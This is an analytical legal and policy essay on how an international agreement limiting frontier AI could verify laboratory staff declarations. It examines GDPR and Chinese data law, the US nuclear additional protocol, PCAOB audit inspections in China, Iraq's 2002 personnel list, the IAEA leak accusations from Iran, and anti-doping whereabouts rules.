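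The effect of a right to withhold information depends on whether it is in national law or in the agreement. Under international law, a state normally cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. A French or Chinese secrecy rule could therefore stop a laboratory from answering an inspector and still leave the state in breach. If the agreement contains the exemption, a state that uses it properly is not in breach.

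### What the EU leaves to its member states

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR accordingly excludes data processed during activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. A French government might conclude that it could exempt the personnel list from the GDPR by calling it a security matter.

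In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument that scrutiny of a security agency is itself a national-security activity. A committee of the Austrian parliament was investigating possible political influence over the country's domestic intelligence agency. It questioned a witness, who later said he was an undercover police investigator, and parliament put the minutes online with his full name although he had asked for anonymity. Austria's data protection authority told him it had no power over parliament. The president of the lower house and the Czech government made the national-security argument before the CJEU.

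The CJEU held that the exemption covers only state authorities engaged in an activity intended to safeguard national security, or an activity in the same category. Because the exemption depends on the activity, an intelligence agency is subject to the GDPR in its other work. A parliamentary committee's investigation of political influence over such an agency did not appear to qualify, though the Austrian court still had to verify the facts. According to the Court's press release, *A parliamentary committee of inquiry must in principle comply* (2024), a committee that did carry out national-security work would be exempt from both the GDPR and the regulator's supervision.

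The judgment also repeats the principle, from a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's working hours, that a state's security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Austria had only one data protection authority, so that authority could hear the complaint even though the Austrian constitution bars the executive from supervising parliament. France would have similar difficulty excluding a ministry's list from the CNIL's oversight if the GDPR applied to the list.

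Article 2(2)(b) also excludes data processing by member states acting under the EU's common foreign and security policy. If the EU adopted a joint position on the AI agreement under that policy, France could argue that its ministry was carrying out the policy when it sent the list. France would not have to show that the matter concerned "national" security, but this exclusion, like the first, covers only the state.

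### Why the laboratory stays under the GDPR

In October 2020, the CJEU decided two cases on whether EU law applies when a state requires private companies to retain or hand over data for national security. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned British orders that required telecoms companies to give the intelligence agencies traffic and location data in bulk. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and others) concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain such data. Several governments argued that Article 4(2) exempted these laws from EU law. The Court disagreed because the companies themselves were processing the data and EU law applied to them.

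The CJEU's press release on both judgments, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), explains that a state cannot require general and indiscriminate transmission or retention of these data, even to safeguard national security. The Court allowed an exception for retention. According to *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020), a note from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, a state facing a genuine and serious threat to national security can order companies to keep the data for as long as strictly necessary, and can extend the period if the threat continues. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

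These cases mostly interpreted the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, but their reasoning should also apply to an AI laboratory's payroll. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court also applied the GDPR to companies that host online content, and in the Austrian case it limited the GDPR's exemption to state authorities. So if French law compels the Paris laboratory to report its staff, the laboratory remains subject to the GDPR, even if it sends the report to an intelligence service.

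An employee could also use the 2020 judgments to challenge the reporting law itself. The 1,200 people the laboratory leaves off its declaration might argue that the state was letting inspectors search their records indiscriminately. France would have good answers, because payroll records reveal far less than a population's communications, the law would cover only a few employers, and inspectors looking for omitted engineers have to check undeclared staff. But a law that covered every technology company in France, with no end date and no independent review, would be much harder to defend.

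### Whether treaty verification is national security

If the laboratory remains under the GDPR on any view, it is harder to say whether the ministry does. The CJEU's definition of national security includes activities that protect essential state functions and the fundamental interests of society. States would presumably limit frontier AI because they feared that it could help attackers disable infrastructure or build weapons, or that its developers could lose control of it. Deciding which names to show foreign inspectors is also partly counter-espionage. On this reading, the whole process of collecting and sending the list is national-security work.

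The opposing reading is that the ministry is regulating civilian companies. France declares its staff to reassure other states, and becomes safer only indirectly, by getting similar declarations from Beijing and San Francisco in return. Good scrutiny of an intelligence agency presumably makes a country safer too, but that was not enough for the exemption to apply in the Austrian case. The Court had earlier refused to extend the exemption to drivers' penalty points or the organisation of elections. Arms control is not purely national in the EU either, since European Commission inspectors check civil nuclear material under the Euratom treaty.

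The second reading is more convincing for routine declarations, because the Court interprets the exemption strictly and looks at what an authority is doing. But if French counter-intelligence officers search the list for people whom a foreign service may be trying to recruit, they are protecting national security on either reading. No court has considered an AI agreement. If a ministry relied on the exemption and lost in court, it would have sent 800 names abroad unlawfully.

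| Step | If verification is civilian regulation | If verification is national security |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory reports 800 people to the ministry | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |
| The ministry stores and checks the list | GDPR applies | Outside the GDPR |
| Counter-intelligence officers look for recruitment attempts | Outside the GDPR | Outside the GDPR |
| The ministry sends the list to the verification body | GDPR applies, including its transfer rules | Outside the GDPR |
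| The laboratory shows its payroll to an inspector | GDPR applies, including its transfer rules | GDPR applies, including its transfer rules |

Even on the reading most favourable to the government, the national-security exemption covers only the records that pass through the ministry. It does not cover a payroll check at the laboratory, which a verifier has more reason to trust.

### What Article 23 can and cannot restrict

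Even where the GDPR applies, France can limit some of its effects. Article 23 allows it to restrict by law the rights in Articles 12 to 22, which include notice, access and objection, and the duty in Article 34 to tell people about a serious data breach. The law can also restrict the general principles in Article 5 so far as they correspond to those rights. It must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Permitted aims include national security, defence, and inspections connected with the exercise of official authority in those fields.

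France could therefore delay telling the 800 about an inspection, or refuse to tell one engineer that the security services were examining her row, but it would have to pass a law first. In the Austrian case, the CJEU saw no sign that parliament had claimed a security reason for publishing the witness's name, or that any law allowed parliament to publish it on that ground.

Article 23 does not mention Article 6 or Chapter V, so even with a well-drafted restriction, the laboratory still needs a reporting statute and a lawful route for the transfer.

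Keeping staff uninformed would also weaken verification, because an engineer left off the list can discover the omission only if her colleagues receive notices and she does not. Delaying the notices by a few weeks would do much less harm than never sending them.

### Limits that remain outside the GDPR

When a French ministry's work falls outside the GDPR, it is still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights and to the separate rules for state security and defence in France's own data protection law. In *Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights criticised Sweden's law on bulk interception, partly because it did not require officials to consider a person's privacy before passing intelligence to foreign partners. A personnel list is less intrusive than intercepted messages, but a ministry that sent one abroad without considering the privacy of the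 people on it would face the same criticism.

The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, is more permissive. It lets states depart from many of its rules to protect state security, if the law allows it and the departure is necessary in a democratic society. States can also exclude whole categories of files by declaration.

Convention 108+, an updated version opened for signature in October 2018, removes the option of excluding whole categories of data. Exceptions for national security and defence would have to be based in law, necessary and proportionate, and independent and effective review would still be required. A government that had ratified it could not exempt an entire personnel list by labelling it defence data. The update needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and had just over 30 by early 2025. Whether it has since reached 38 is unconfirmed.

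### Britain's ministerial certificates

Britain's exemption goes further than Article 23 of the GDPR. Under section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a controller can disregard most individual rights and the rules on transfers abroad where this is required to safeguard national security or for defence purposes. The processing must still be lawful and have a legal ground. Private companies can use the exemption too, so a laboratory in London might be able to show its payroll to an inspector without the safeguards that a Paris laboratory needs.

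Under section 27, a minister can certify that the exemption is required, and the certificate is conclusive evidence of that. The certificate can describe the data in general terms and cover future processing. Anyone it directly affects can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. In 2001, under an earlier act, a tribunal quashed a certificate that let the security service MI5 refuse to tell the MP Norman Baker whether it held a file on him. The tribunal objected that the certificate let MI5 respond this way to everyone without considering each request.

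A certificate for the London list would protect the laboratory from complaints under data protection law. It would not require the laboratory to open its records, and it would not excuse Britain from its obligations to the verification body if ministers decided to keep the names secret.

### The right to withhold in EU law

Article 346(1)(a) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also allows a member state to refuse to supply information if it considers disclosure "contrary to the essential interests of its security". If the EU joined the AI agreement and the European Commission collected lists from the member states, France could use Article 346 to withhold the names of 50 engineers who also worked on its nuclear deterrent.

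Article 346 protects France only from demands under EU law. If France had joined the agreement in its own right and promised the verification body a complete list, it would also need an exemption in the agreement. The laboratory cannot invoke Article 346 itself, because the right belongs to the state.

A member state has wide discretion over its essential security interests, but the CJEU reviews how it uses Article 346. Austria relied on the article when it gave a printing company contracts for passports and other secure documents without a tender. In 2018 the Court ruled against Austria because it had not shown that a tender with confidentiality requirements would have failed to protect the information. The Commission could similarly ask France why its officials could not read the 50 rows in a secure room.

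### China's waivers of notice and secrecy as refusal

The PIPL has no general exemption for national security. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies, subject to a short set of special rules. The main relief they get concerns what they must tell people.

Under Article 18, neither the laboratory nor the ministry has to give the Beijing engineer the usual notice if a law or administrative regulation requires confidentiality or does not require notice. Article 35 also exempts state bodies when notice would hinder their statutory duties, and the ministry would presumably decide for itself when that applies. In the same situations, Article 45 removes the engineer's right to see and copy her data, so she could not find out by asking.

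The waivers let China use the list without telling the people on it, but they do less for a laboratory that exports the list itself. Article 18 refers to the general notice in Article 17, whereas Article 39 separately requires the exporter to tell each person on the list who the foreign recipient is. A regulator might read the waiver as covering both notices, but the text does not settle this. The waivers also leave in place the export conditions, the ministry's duty to carry out a security assessment and the blocking provisions.

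If the authorities classify the list under the state secrets law, the laboratory cannot show it to an inspector without further approval. The duty of confidentiality also triggers the waiver in Article 18. A single decision can therefore keep the names from the verification body and keep an engineer on the list from learning what happened to her entry. In France, officials would have to justify those two steps under different rules.

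Since Beijing itself decides what to classify, the verification body should not treat such a refusal as a legal obstacle outside the government's control.

### The exclusion in the American nuclear protocol

Arms control already has an example of an exemption inside the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency's members negotiated a Model Additional Protocol, under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and admits inspectors to more places. The US version entered into force in January 2009, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

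The NRC's FAQ, *Additional Protocol*, describes the US protocol as nearly identical to the IAEA's model except for one article on national security. Article 1.b excludes cases in which the protocol would give the IAEA access to activities with "direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the legal analysis that Secretary of State Colin Powell submitted to the president with the protocol, the United States has sole discretion over when to use the exclusion. The United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at civil sites, and the IAEA accepts this.

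The exclusion covers declarations as well as inspections. Congress recorded in the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol that the United States will not allow inspections of excluded activities or declare any information about them. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the American declaration what has been left out.

The Pentagon decides case by case whether to give IAEA inspectors access to a contractor's location. Under its procurement rules, the DFARS, a programme manager who learns that a contractor must report to the IAEA can either assess whether and how inspectors could have access or write a justification for excluding them from that location. The justification goes to a treaty office within the American government, so the IAEA has no opportunity to challenge it.

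The protocol's other tool, *managed access*, lets inspectors in but limits what they see. Staff might cover equipment, switch off a screen or put documents away before the visit. Any state with an additional protocol can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the American nuclear security agency NNSA, lists arranging it among the IAEA's duties. The United States can also use managed access for activities of direct national security significance, a right that non-nuclear-weapon states lack.

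Under the model protocol, ordinary managed access must still let the IAEA do what it needs to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is at the location. A host that covers a machine may have to answer the inspector's question in another way, but the United States does not have to if it invokes the national-security exclusion.

### Leaving military staff off a personnel list

The IAEA can tolerate the American national-security exclusion because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state that accepts inspection voluntarily, so the agency is not trying to find out whether it has nuclear weapons. Powell's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that the United States wanted to show other countries that inspections would not put their companies at a commercial disadvantage, and that the protocol contains no arms control undertakings. An AI agreement would have to limit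 the United States and China themselves, so letting them exclude military work would remove part of what inspectors were there to check.

Governments would probably still ask for the exclusion. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence.

Suppose 40 of the 800 frontier AI staff at the San Francisco laboratory work on a Pentagon contract. With a military exclusion, the company declares the other 760. An inspector who opens the full payroll of 2,000 finds 1,240 undeclared employees and has to ask about each one who could plausibly be an engineer. If the exclusion also covers information associated with military work, the company can remove the 40 from the payroll it shows, and the inspector sees 1,960 employees with no sign that anyone is missing.

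A year later, the company moves another 300 people to a Pentagon-funded training run, and the list shrinks to 460. The verification body cannot tell from the list whether the company has cut back its work or continued it under a military contract. A state that wanted to exceed a training limit could put the project under its defence ministry, and leaving the engineers off the list would then be lawful. The same model can serve soldiers and civilians, so separating military staff from the rest would be difficult even for an honest government.

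The exclusion would also protect the 40 poorly. If they appear on the March list but not the June list, while their public profiles still show the same employer, anyone with both lists can pick them out as people who probably do secret work. The government could reduce this risk by excluding people before their first declaration, but engineers move between civilian and military projects after they join.

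Managed access would fit a personnel list better. The company could leave the 40 rows on the list and cover only the project field, so that the inspector could still count the people and confirm that they were on the payroll. The agreement could not copy the nuclear protocol entirely, because the protocol prevents the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the search for omitted engineers has to be systematic. A dishonest government could also claim that hidden engineers were doing military work and cover their rows too, so the inspector would need a way to test that claim without reading the project field.

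## Cases in which named records reached foreign or international inspectors

No government is known to have given inspectors a list of its AI staff, but several have let foreign or international bodies see other records about named people. In the closest precedent, American inspectors have since 2022 read the files of audit firms in China. Chinese law restricts foreign access to those files much as it would restrict access to a Chinese list of AI staff.

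### Why China kept American audit inspectors out

A company whose shares trade in the United States must hire an outside auditor to check its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those auditors, including foreign ones. The board's inspectors ask for *work papers*, in which an audit team records its tests. These papers show who carried out and reviewed each test, and may also contain the client's contracts or payroll. Inspectors then question the auditors. The PCAOB needs names to do this work, although collecting them isn't its purpose.

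China refused access for most of the next two decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules in 2009 that limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds. The law firm Akin Gump says that Chinese companies and their auditors, with official support, cited secrecy law to withhold documents from American regulators. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016. The PCAOB decided that the pilot gave it too little access, and the talks stalled.

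China and the PCAOB disagreed about who would see the audit papers first. Flook, in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, quotes the board's 2021 finding that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before the PCAOB did, and on granting access only under a cooperation agreement. The board had accepted similar legal requirements elsewhere and had agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. The law firm Skadden (2021) lists laws that had obstructed the PCAOB abroad, including personal data laws, state secrecy laws and "gatekeeper" laws, which let an auditor hand over papers only through a local regulator. By late 2021 China had all of these, including the blocking provisions of the DSL and the PIPL.

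*US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) describes a 2012 case, *Standard Water*, in which Hong Kong's High Court held that mainland rules did not impose a blanket ban on sending audit work papers across the border. An auditor who needed approval had to ask for it. Under a later memorandum, Hong Kong's audit regulator received its first mainland papers directly from the Chinese finance ministry in December 2020, and it had completed two investigations with such papers by August 2021. China could therefore release these files under its existing laws when it trusted the recipient.

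### The threat that ended the refusal

Congress applied pressure through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority's position kept the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years running. In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally found that it could not carry out complete inspections in mainland China or Hong Kong. The finding affected 15 audit firms, whose 191 listed clients had a combined value of about $1.9 trillion. The first trading bans would have followed in 2024.

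China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. The Congressional Research Service thinks the act probably prompted the agreement, and the timing supports that view. But Jones Day's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* notes that five Chinese state-owned companies had moved to withdraw from American exchanges shortly before the signing.

China accepted inspection because its companies would otherwise have lost their American listings. A laboratory in Beijing may have no such listing, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to make another benefit conditional on inspection, such as access to advanced chips. The five departures also show how the most sensitive organisations can escape this kind of inspection by giving up the benefit. The PCAOB has no reason to inspect a company that no longer sells shares to Americans, but a limit on frontier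 AI would achieve little if a laboratory could avoid it by giving up its chip imports.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments have not published the agreement, reportedly at China's request, but each issued a summary. The American summary is in the PCAOB's *CHINA AGREEMENT* (2022) and the *Statement of Protocol*, a set of questions and answers from the market regulator, the SEC. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* compares these with the CSRC's questions and answers, and the Congressional Research Service does the same in more detail.

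| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to inspect | The PCAOB decides alone, without consulting China | The two sides communicate fully and plan inspections together |
| Getting the papers | Inspectors see everything, with no redactions | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them on |
| Personal data | Inspectors view the data under a "view only" procedure and can keep what they need | The two sides must agree on how to use and protect the data |
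| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to all staff involved in the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sharing with the SEC | The PCAOB may pass on any information, including personal data | Chinese laws and regulations govern transfers |
| Governing law | American law requires complete access | The DSL, the PIPL, the rules on overseas listings and other Chinese laws govern access |

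Some of these differences are less serious than they look. Papers can pass through the CSRC and still arrive complete, and the PCAOB can question an auditor directly with a Chinese official in the room. The agreement also let each government say that its own law had prevailed. If the CSRC hands over a complete file, a competent Chinese authority has approved the disclosure, as the blocking provisions require, and the PCAOB has the full access that Congress demanded.

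The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on personal data. According to the SEC, inspectors read a limited set of "Restricted Data", which includes personally identifiable information, on a view-only basis, as the PCAOB had done in other countries. But the PCAOB may keep restricted data when it needs them to support a finding, and may give them to the SEC, which can use them for all its purposes, including enforcement. China's description, as Hogan Lovells summarises it, refers to "special data protection measures". Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether those measures limit what the PCAOB may keep.

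View-only access would suit a payroll check well. An inspector in Beijing could compare the 800 declared names with the full staff records on a screen and copy only the rows that did not match. The inspector must have the right to keep those rows, because anyone who found 50 undeclared engineers and left without a copy would have no evidence to support the accusation. The laboratory or the ministry would still need a legal ground for showing the records.

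Having a government official in the interview room is a bigger problem for AI inspections than for audits. Auditors describe work that the state usually has no reason to hide, while an engineer might have to reveal her government's secret training project in front of one of its officials. An agreement on AI should therefore give inspectors the right to interview people without officials present, a right that the audit agreement, as China describes it, does not include.

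Davis Polk also expects the audited companies to share in decisions about state secrets, because they choose what to give their auditors. A file can therefore reach the inspector unredacted but without the material the company withheld. A laboratory could similarly record secret assignments outside its ordinary staff system, so an inspector would have to compare the staff records with records the personnel department does not control, such as computer accounts.

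### The inspections of 2022

The PCAOB tested the agreement within months. The PCAOB (2022) reports that it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong.

The board first chose five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. It added one more at each firm after learning about work the firms had done for other auditors, and an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. It deliberately chose from the types of audit that China had previously refused to open to inspectors, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

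Inspectors read thousands of pages. To test whether documents could leave, they asked for one batch halfway through and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The PCAOB had also given the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing, and finished taking their testimony on 11 November. It reported that China had not withheld or redacted anything and had arranged every interview the board requested. On 15 December the board withdrew its 2021 finding, which removed the immediate threat of trading bans.

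The China Securities Regulatory Commission (2022) welcomed the decision but gave a different account of the same weeks. It said that the Americans had obtained the papers through Chinese regulators, that Chinese officials had taken part when the Americans questioned staff, and that China had given personal information special treatment under the agreement. It concluded that the work had complied with Chinese information security law.

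The PCAOB has fairly good evidence that neither the firms nor the CSRC had thoroughly removed damaging material from the files for the eight audits. It chose the hard cases, and its inspectors found many potential faults, similar in type and number to what it usually finds on a first visit. Its reports, published in May 2023, recorded serious faults in seven of the eight audits. However, the sample was small and covered only two firms.

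Meeting in Hong Kong was convenient but did not remove the legal problem. Sassi and colleagues consider the venue sensible, partly because it does not count as "offshore" for this purpose. The Congressional Research Service points out that the DSL also limits transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong, and it worried that working there would distance inspectors from the people and papers they wanted. That concern matters more for a personnel check, because inspectors in Hong Kong can review documents sent there but cannot walk through a laboratory in Beijing and ask who works at an empty desk.

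### Whether access has lasted

American inspectors were still working in China in October 2026 and were no longer confined to Hong Kong. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai during a four-day visit, the first to the mainland by a head of the board. On 14 October he met the chairman of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing.

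The inspections have led to penalties against named people. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records $7.9 million in fines in November 2023 against three China-based firms and four individuals. In July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and its only partner over audit work for clients including the coffee chain Luckin (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)). An AI engineer could reasonably fear similar treatment if inspectors could pass her interview to a prosecutor or a visa office, so the agreement would need stricter limits on how inspectors use information than those the SEC describes.

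Whether access is still complete is disputed. In December 2022, then SEC chairman Gary Gensler confirmed that China had complied, "at least in 2022" (CCH). His successor, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would examine whether access to the auditors of Chinese companies was robust (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (China Economic Review, 2026) presents the October visit as part of an effort to preserve the agreement under this scrutiny.

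These suspicions are unconfirmed. If the PCAOB did find obstruction, it could act without waiting for an annual review, and Congress has since shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The threat of a ban has probably helped preserve access, but only the United States can make it. The CSRC calls the audit agreement reciprocal, but few American companies list shares in China, so Chinese regulators have little to inspect in return. Under an AI agreement, China would expect to send inspectors to San Francisco, and the United States would have to grant them the same access it demanded in Beijing.

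### How European regulators share auditors' data

European countries also kept the PCAOB out for years, and they resolved the dispute mainly through data protection terms. A 2006 EU directive lets audit papers go to a foreign regulator only if the European Commission has found that regulator adequate and it has a reciprocal working arrangement with its European counterpart. The Commission first approved the PCAOB and the SEC in 2010. The approval covers how they supervise auditors and protect confidential information. Transfers of personal data still need an adequacy decision or another safeguard under the GDPR.

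France's audit regulator signed a cooperation agreement with the PCAOB in 2013. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, the two needed a separate arrangement for auditors' personal data. They chose a non-binding administrative one, which needs the CNIL's authorisation. The records were mostly professional, such as auditors' names, roles and work on a particular audit.

The EDPB reviewed the French draft in February 2021. The draft limited use of the data to audit supervision, gave people rights to see and correct their data, and provided for complaints and independent review. Because the PCAOB had a legal duty to share information with the SEC, the draft required the PCAOB to first obtain assurances that the SEC would respect comparable safeguards. The EDPB accepted the terms on condition that both regulators respected all of them. Because the arrangement was not legally binding, the EDPB wanted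 the CNIL to monitor how onward sharing, complaints and oversight worked in practice, and to suspend transfers if the safeguards failed.

| | China and the PCAOB | France and the PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Main objection | State secrecy and control over the papers | Auditors' privacy and confidentiality |
| Protection for personal data | View-only access and unpublished special measures | Published limits on use, individual rights and complaints |
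| Passing data to the SEC | Allowed for all SEC purposes, by the American account | Allowed after assurances from the SEC |
| Who can stop the transfers | The Chinese authorities | The French regulator or the CNIL |

An auditor in Paris can find out what the PCAOB may do with her name, while an auditor in Shanghai has to trust two governments that describe the rules differently. For the engineers, the French arrangement is clearly the better model. But it would be harder to extend to an AI agreement than it looks, because the PCAOB had a long record and a narrow task when the EDPB assessed it, and France did not regard the United States as an adversary from whom it had to conceal who its accountants were. The PCAOB also requests papers for particular inspections and does not receive a standing list of every auditor in France and each one's clients.

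### Iraq's list under Resolution 1441

Iraq is the clearest case of a state having to name its weapons personnel to an international body. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures when peace is under threat. The resolution gave inspectors the right to the names of all current and former personnel of Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, including those at associated research and production sites. Inspectors could interview any of them in private and take them and their families abroad for the interviews.

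Iraq handed over its list at the end of December 2002. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical, biological and missile programmes, told the Security Council that the list contained about 400 names in those fields. The previous inspectorate had interviewed more than 3,500 people connected with the same programmes or found their names in documents. After Blix complained in Baghdad, Iraq added about 80 names, which brought its total to roughly a seventh of the number the UN already knew.

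The inspectors also had little success with interviews. By 7 March they had asked 38 people to speak in private, and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Nobody went abroad for an interview. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March.

Blix could recognise the gaps only because his predecessors had spent most of the 1990s collecting names. An AI verification body would have no such archive, although it could assemble part of one from research papers, patents and professional profiles. This would help it find researchers missing from a list, but would be of little use for finding system administrators who publish nothing.

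The gaps in Iraq's lists were also easy to misread. American investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq may have left names out because of fear, poor records or reluctance to cooperate, none of which would have meant that the missing people were hiding weapons. If Paris omits 50 engineers from its list, the verification body should treat this as a reason to ask questions and look at other evidence, not as proof of a secret project.

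Resolution 1441 is a weak model for a voluntary agreement because Iraq did not freely consent to it. Iraq had lost a war in 1991 and was under sanctions, and the resolution warned of "serious consequences" while American troops gathered nearby. National privacy law was irrelevant because obligations under the UN Charter take priority over other treaties, although EU courts have reviewed how Europe carries out Council measures. The Council could not impose a binding demand for names on the main AI powers in this way, because China, France and the United States can each veto a resolution. Iraq's list was poor even though the country faced invasion, and a state that can leave the agreement may produce a worse one.

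### Iran's accusation against the nuclear inspectors

A government that fears for its scientists will probably cite Iran's experience. Attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant. An Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that month that the killers might have used information from UN sanctions lists and IAEA interviews with scientists. In June 2025 Iranian media reported that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had passed scientists' names to Israel. Israel attacked Iran that month and, by its own account, killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

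The IAEA has rejected accusations that it leaks names, and its safeguards agreement with Iran obliges it to protect confidential information it obtains. No independent investigator has confirmed the Iranian documents, and Israel could have learned the names in other ways. The Security Council's sanctions resolution of March 2007 publicly listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was killed in 2020, and Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bomb in 2010 and died in the 2025 attack. Israel also stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The IAEA could still have leaked names, but the deaths alone are poor evidence that it did.

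The accusation nonetheless became part of the case for ending inspections. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspections and linked their return to the safety of nuclear sites and scientists. The agency's inspectors left within days. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium. By then inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but not the bombed enrichment plants. The bombing and the return of UN sanctions explain much of this breakdown, so the names alone do not account for it.

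The IAEA could not have proved that it had leaked nothing. A verification body for AI would be more exposed to accusations of leaking, because it would hold identity numbers and job descriptions for hundreds of people in one file, whereas the IAEA's normal declarations concern material and facilities. The body should log who opens each person's entry and when, and let the declaring state inspect the log. The log would not rule out a leak from memory or from the state's own copy, but both sides could examine it before the state expelled the inspectors.

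### Athletes who report where they sleep

Anti-doping is the best example of an international body routinely receiving data on named people. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, leading athletes tell their anti-doping organisation every quarter where they will sleep, train and compete, and name one hour each day when a tester can find them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months can bring a two-year ban. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private foundation based in Montreal, runs the database that holds these filings.

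Athletes accept the anti-doping code to compete, so their consent is no freer than an employee's. Public law has therefore had to support the system. In a 2005 UNESCO convention, states committed to supporting the code, and Canada extended its federal privacy law to WADA in 2015. The GDPR's preamble lists the fight against doping among the important public interests that can justify a transfer abroad. French athletes complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the whereabouts rules violated their privacy. In *FNASS and Others v France* (2018), the Court found a serious interference with private life but accepted it, because less demanding rules would make unannounced tests ineffective.

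The laboratory's staff would have a similar complaint, but it might be easier to answer, since a verifier can learn who works on a project without knowing where they spend the night. France would still have to justify each field on the list. European law also already recognises the fight against doping as a public interest, whereas the public interest in limiting frontier AI would still have to be established.

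In 2016, hackers used stolen passwords to enter WADA's database through an account created for the Rio Olympics, then published the confidential medical exemptions of well-known athletes. The United States later identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence officers. A temporary account for one inspection could expose a personnel list in the same way, so the verification body should limit each account to the laboratory under inspection and close it when the visit ends.

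## Ways to check a list while disclosing fewer names

An agreement could protect the 800 people on the Paris list, and their 1,200 colleagues, by showing inspectors less, which would leave less for hackers to steal from the verification body or for a disloyal inspector to report. Inspectors could read records on site without copying them, check a random sample, compare coded lists, or put questions to an intermediary that holds the names. Most of these methods probably still involve a transfer, so they reduce the harm from a leak more than they reduce the legal work.

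### Reading on site without copies

An inspector at the Paris laboratory, without a phone or camera, uses the laboratory's terminal to compare the 800 declared names with the payroll of 2,000. She sees every name but takes away no file that anyone could steal. If the payroll on the screen is complete, she can find both invented employees and engineers left off the list.

An inspector can test whether the list is complete without seeing more names. The number of people and the total wages shown on the screen should match the figures on which the company paid social insurance that month. A state that controls the insurance office could falsify both sets of figures, but it would have to keep them consistent every month.

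If the inspector finds a discrepancy, she needs evidence of it. American audit inspectors in Hong Kong had view-only access to personal data but could keep what they needed to support a finding. An AI agreement could be stricter and let the inspector note only row numbers. Both sides would seal a copy of the payroll and leave it at the laboratory. An arbitrator would open it if they disagreed.

In the EU, on-site reading is probably a transfer, because the EDPB's definition includes making data available and doesn't require an international organisation to be in a particular place. In China, the answer may depend on where the inspector is. The CAC's guide to applying for a security assessment treats data stored in China as exported if overseas organisations or individuals can query, retrieve, download or export them. That clearly covers an inspector in Vienna who logs in to a server in Beijing.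 It could also cover her visit to Beijing, because the guide's phrase 境外的机构、组织或者个人 ("overseas institutions, organisations or individuals") doesn't specify where they must be when they read the data. A 2017 draft national standard went further and counted data as exported when a company gave them to someone in China who was not subject to Chinese jurisdiction.

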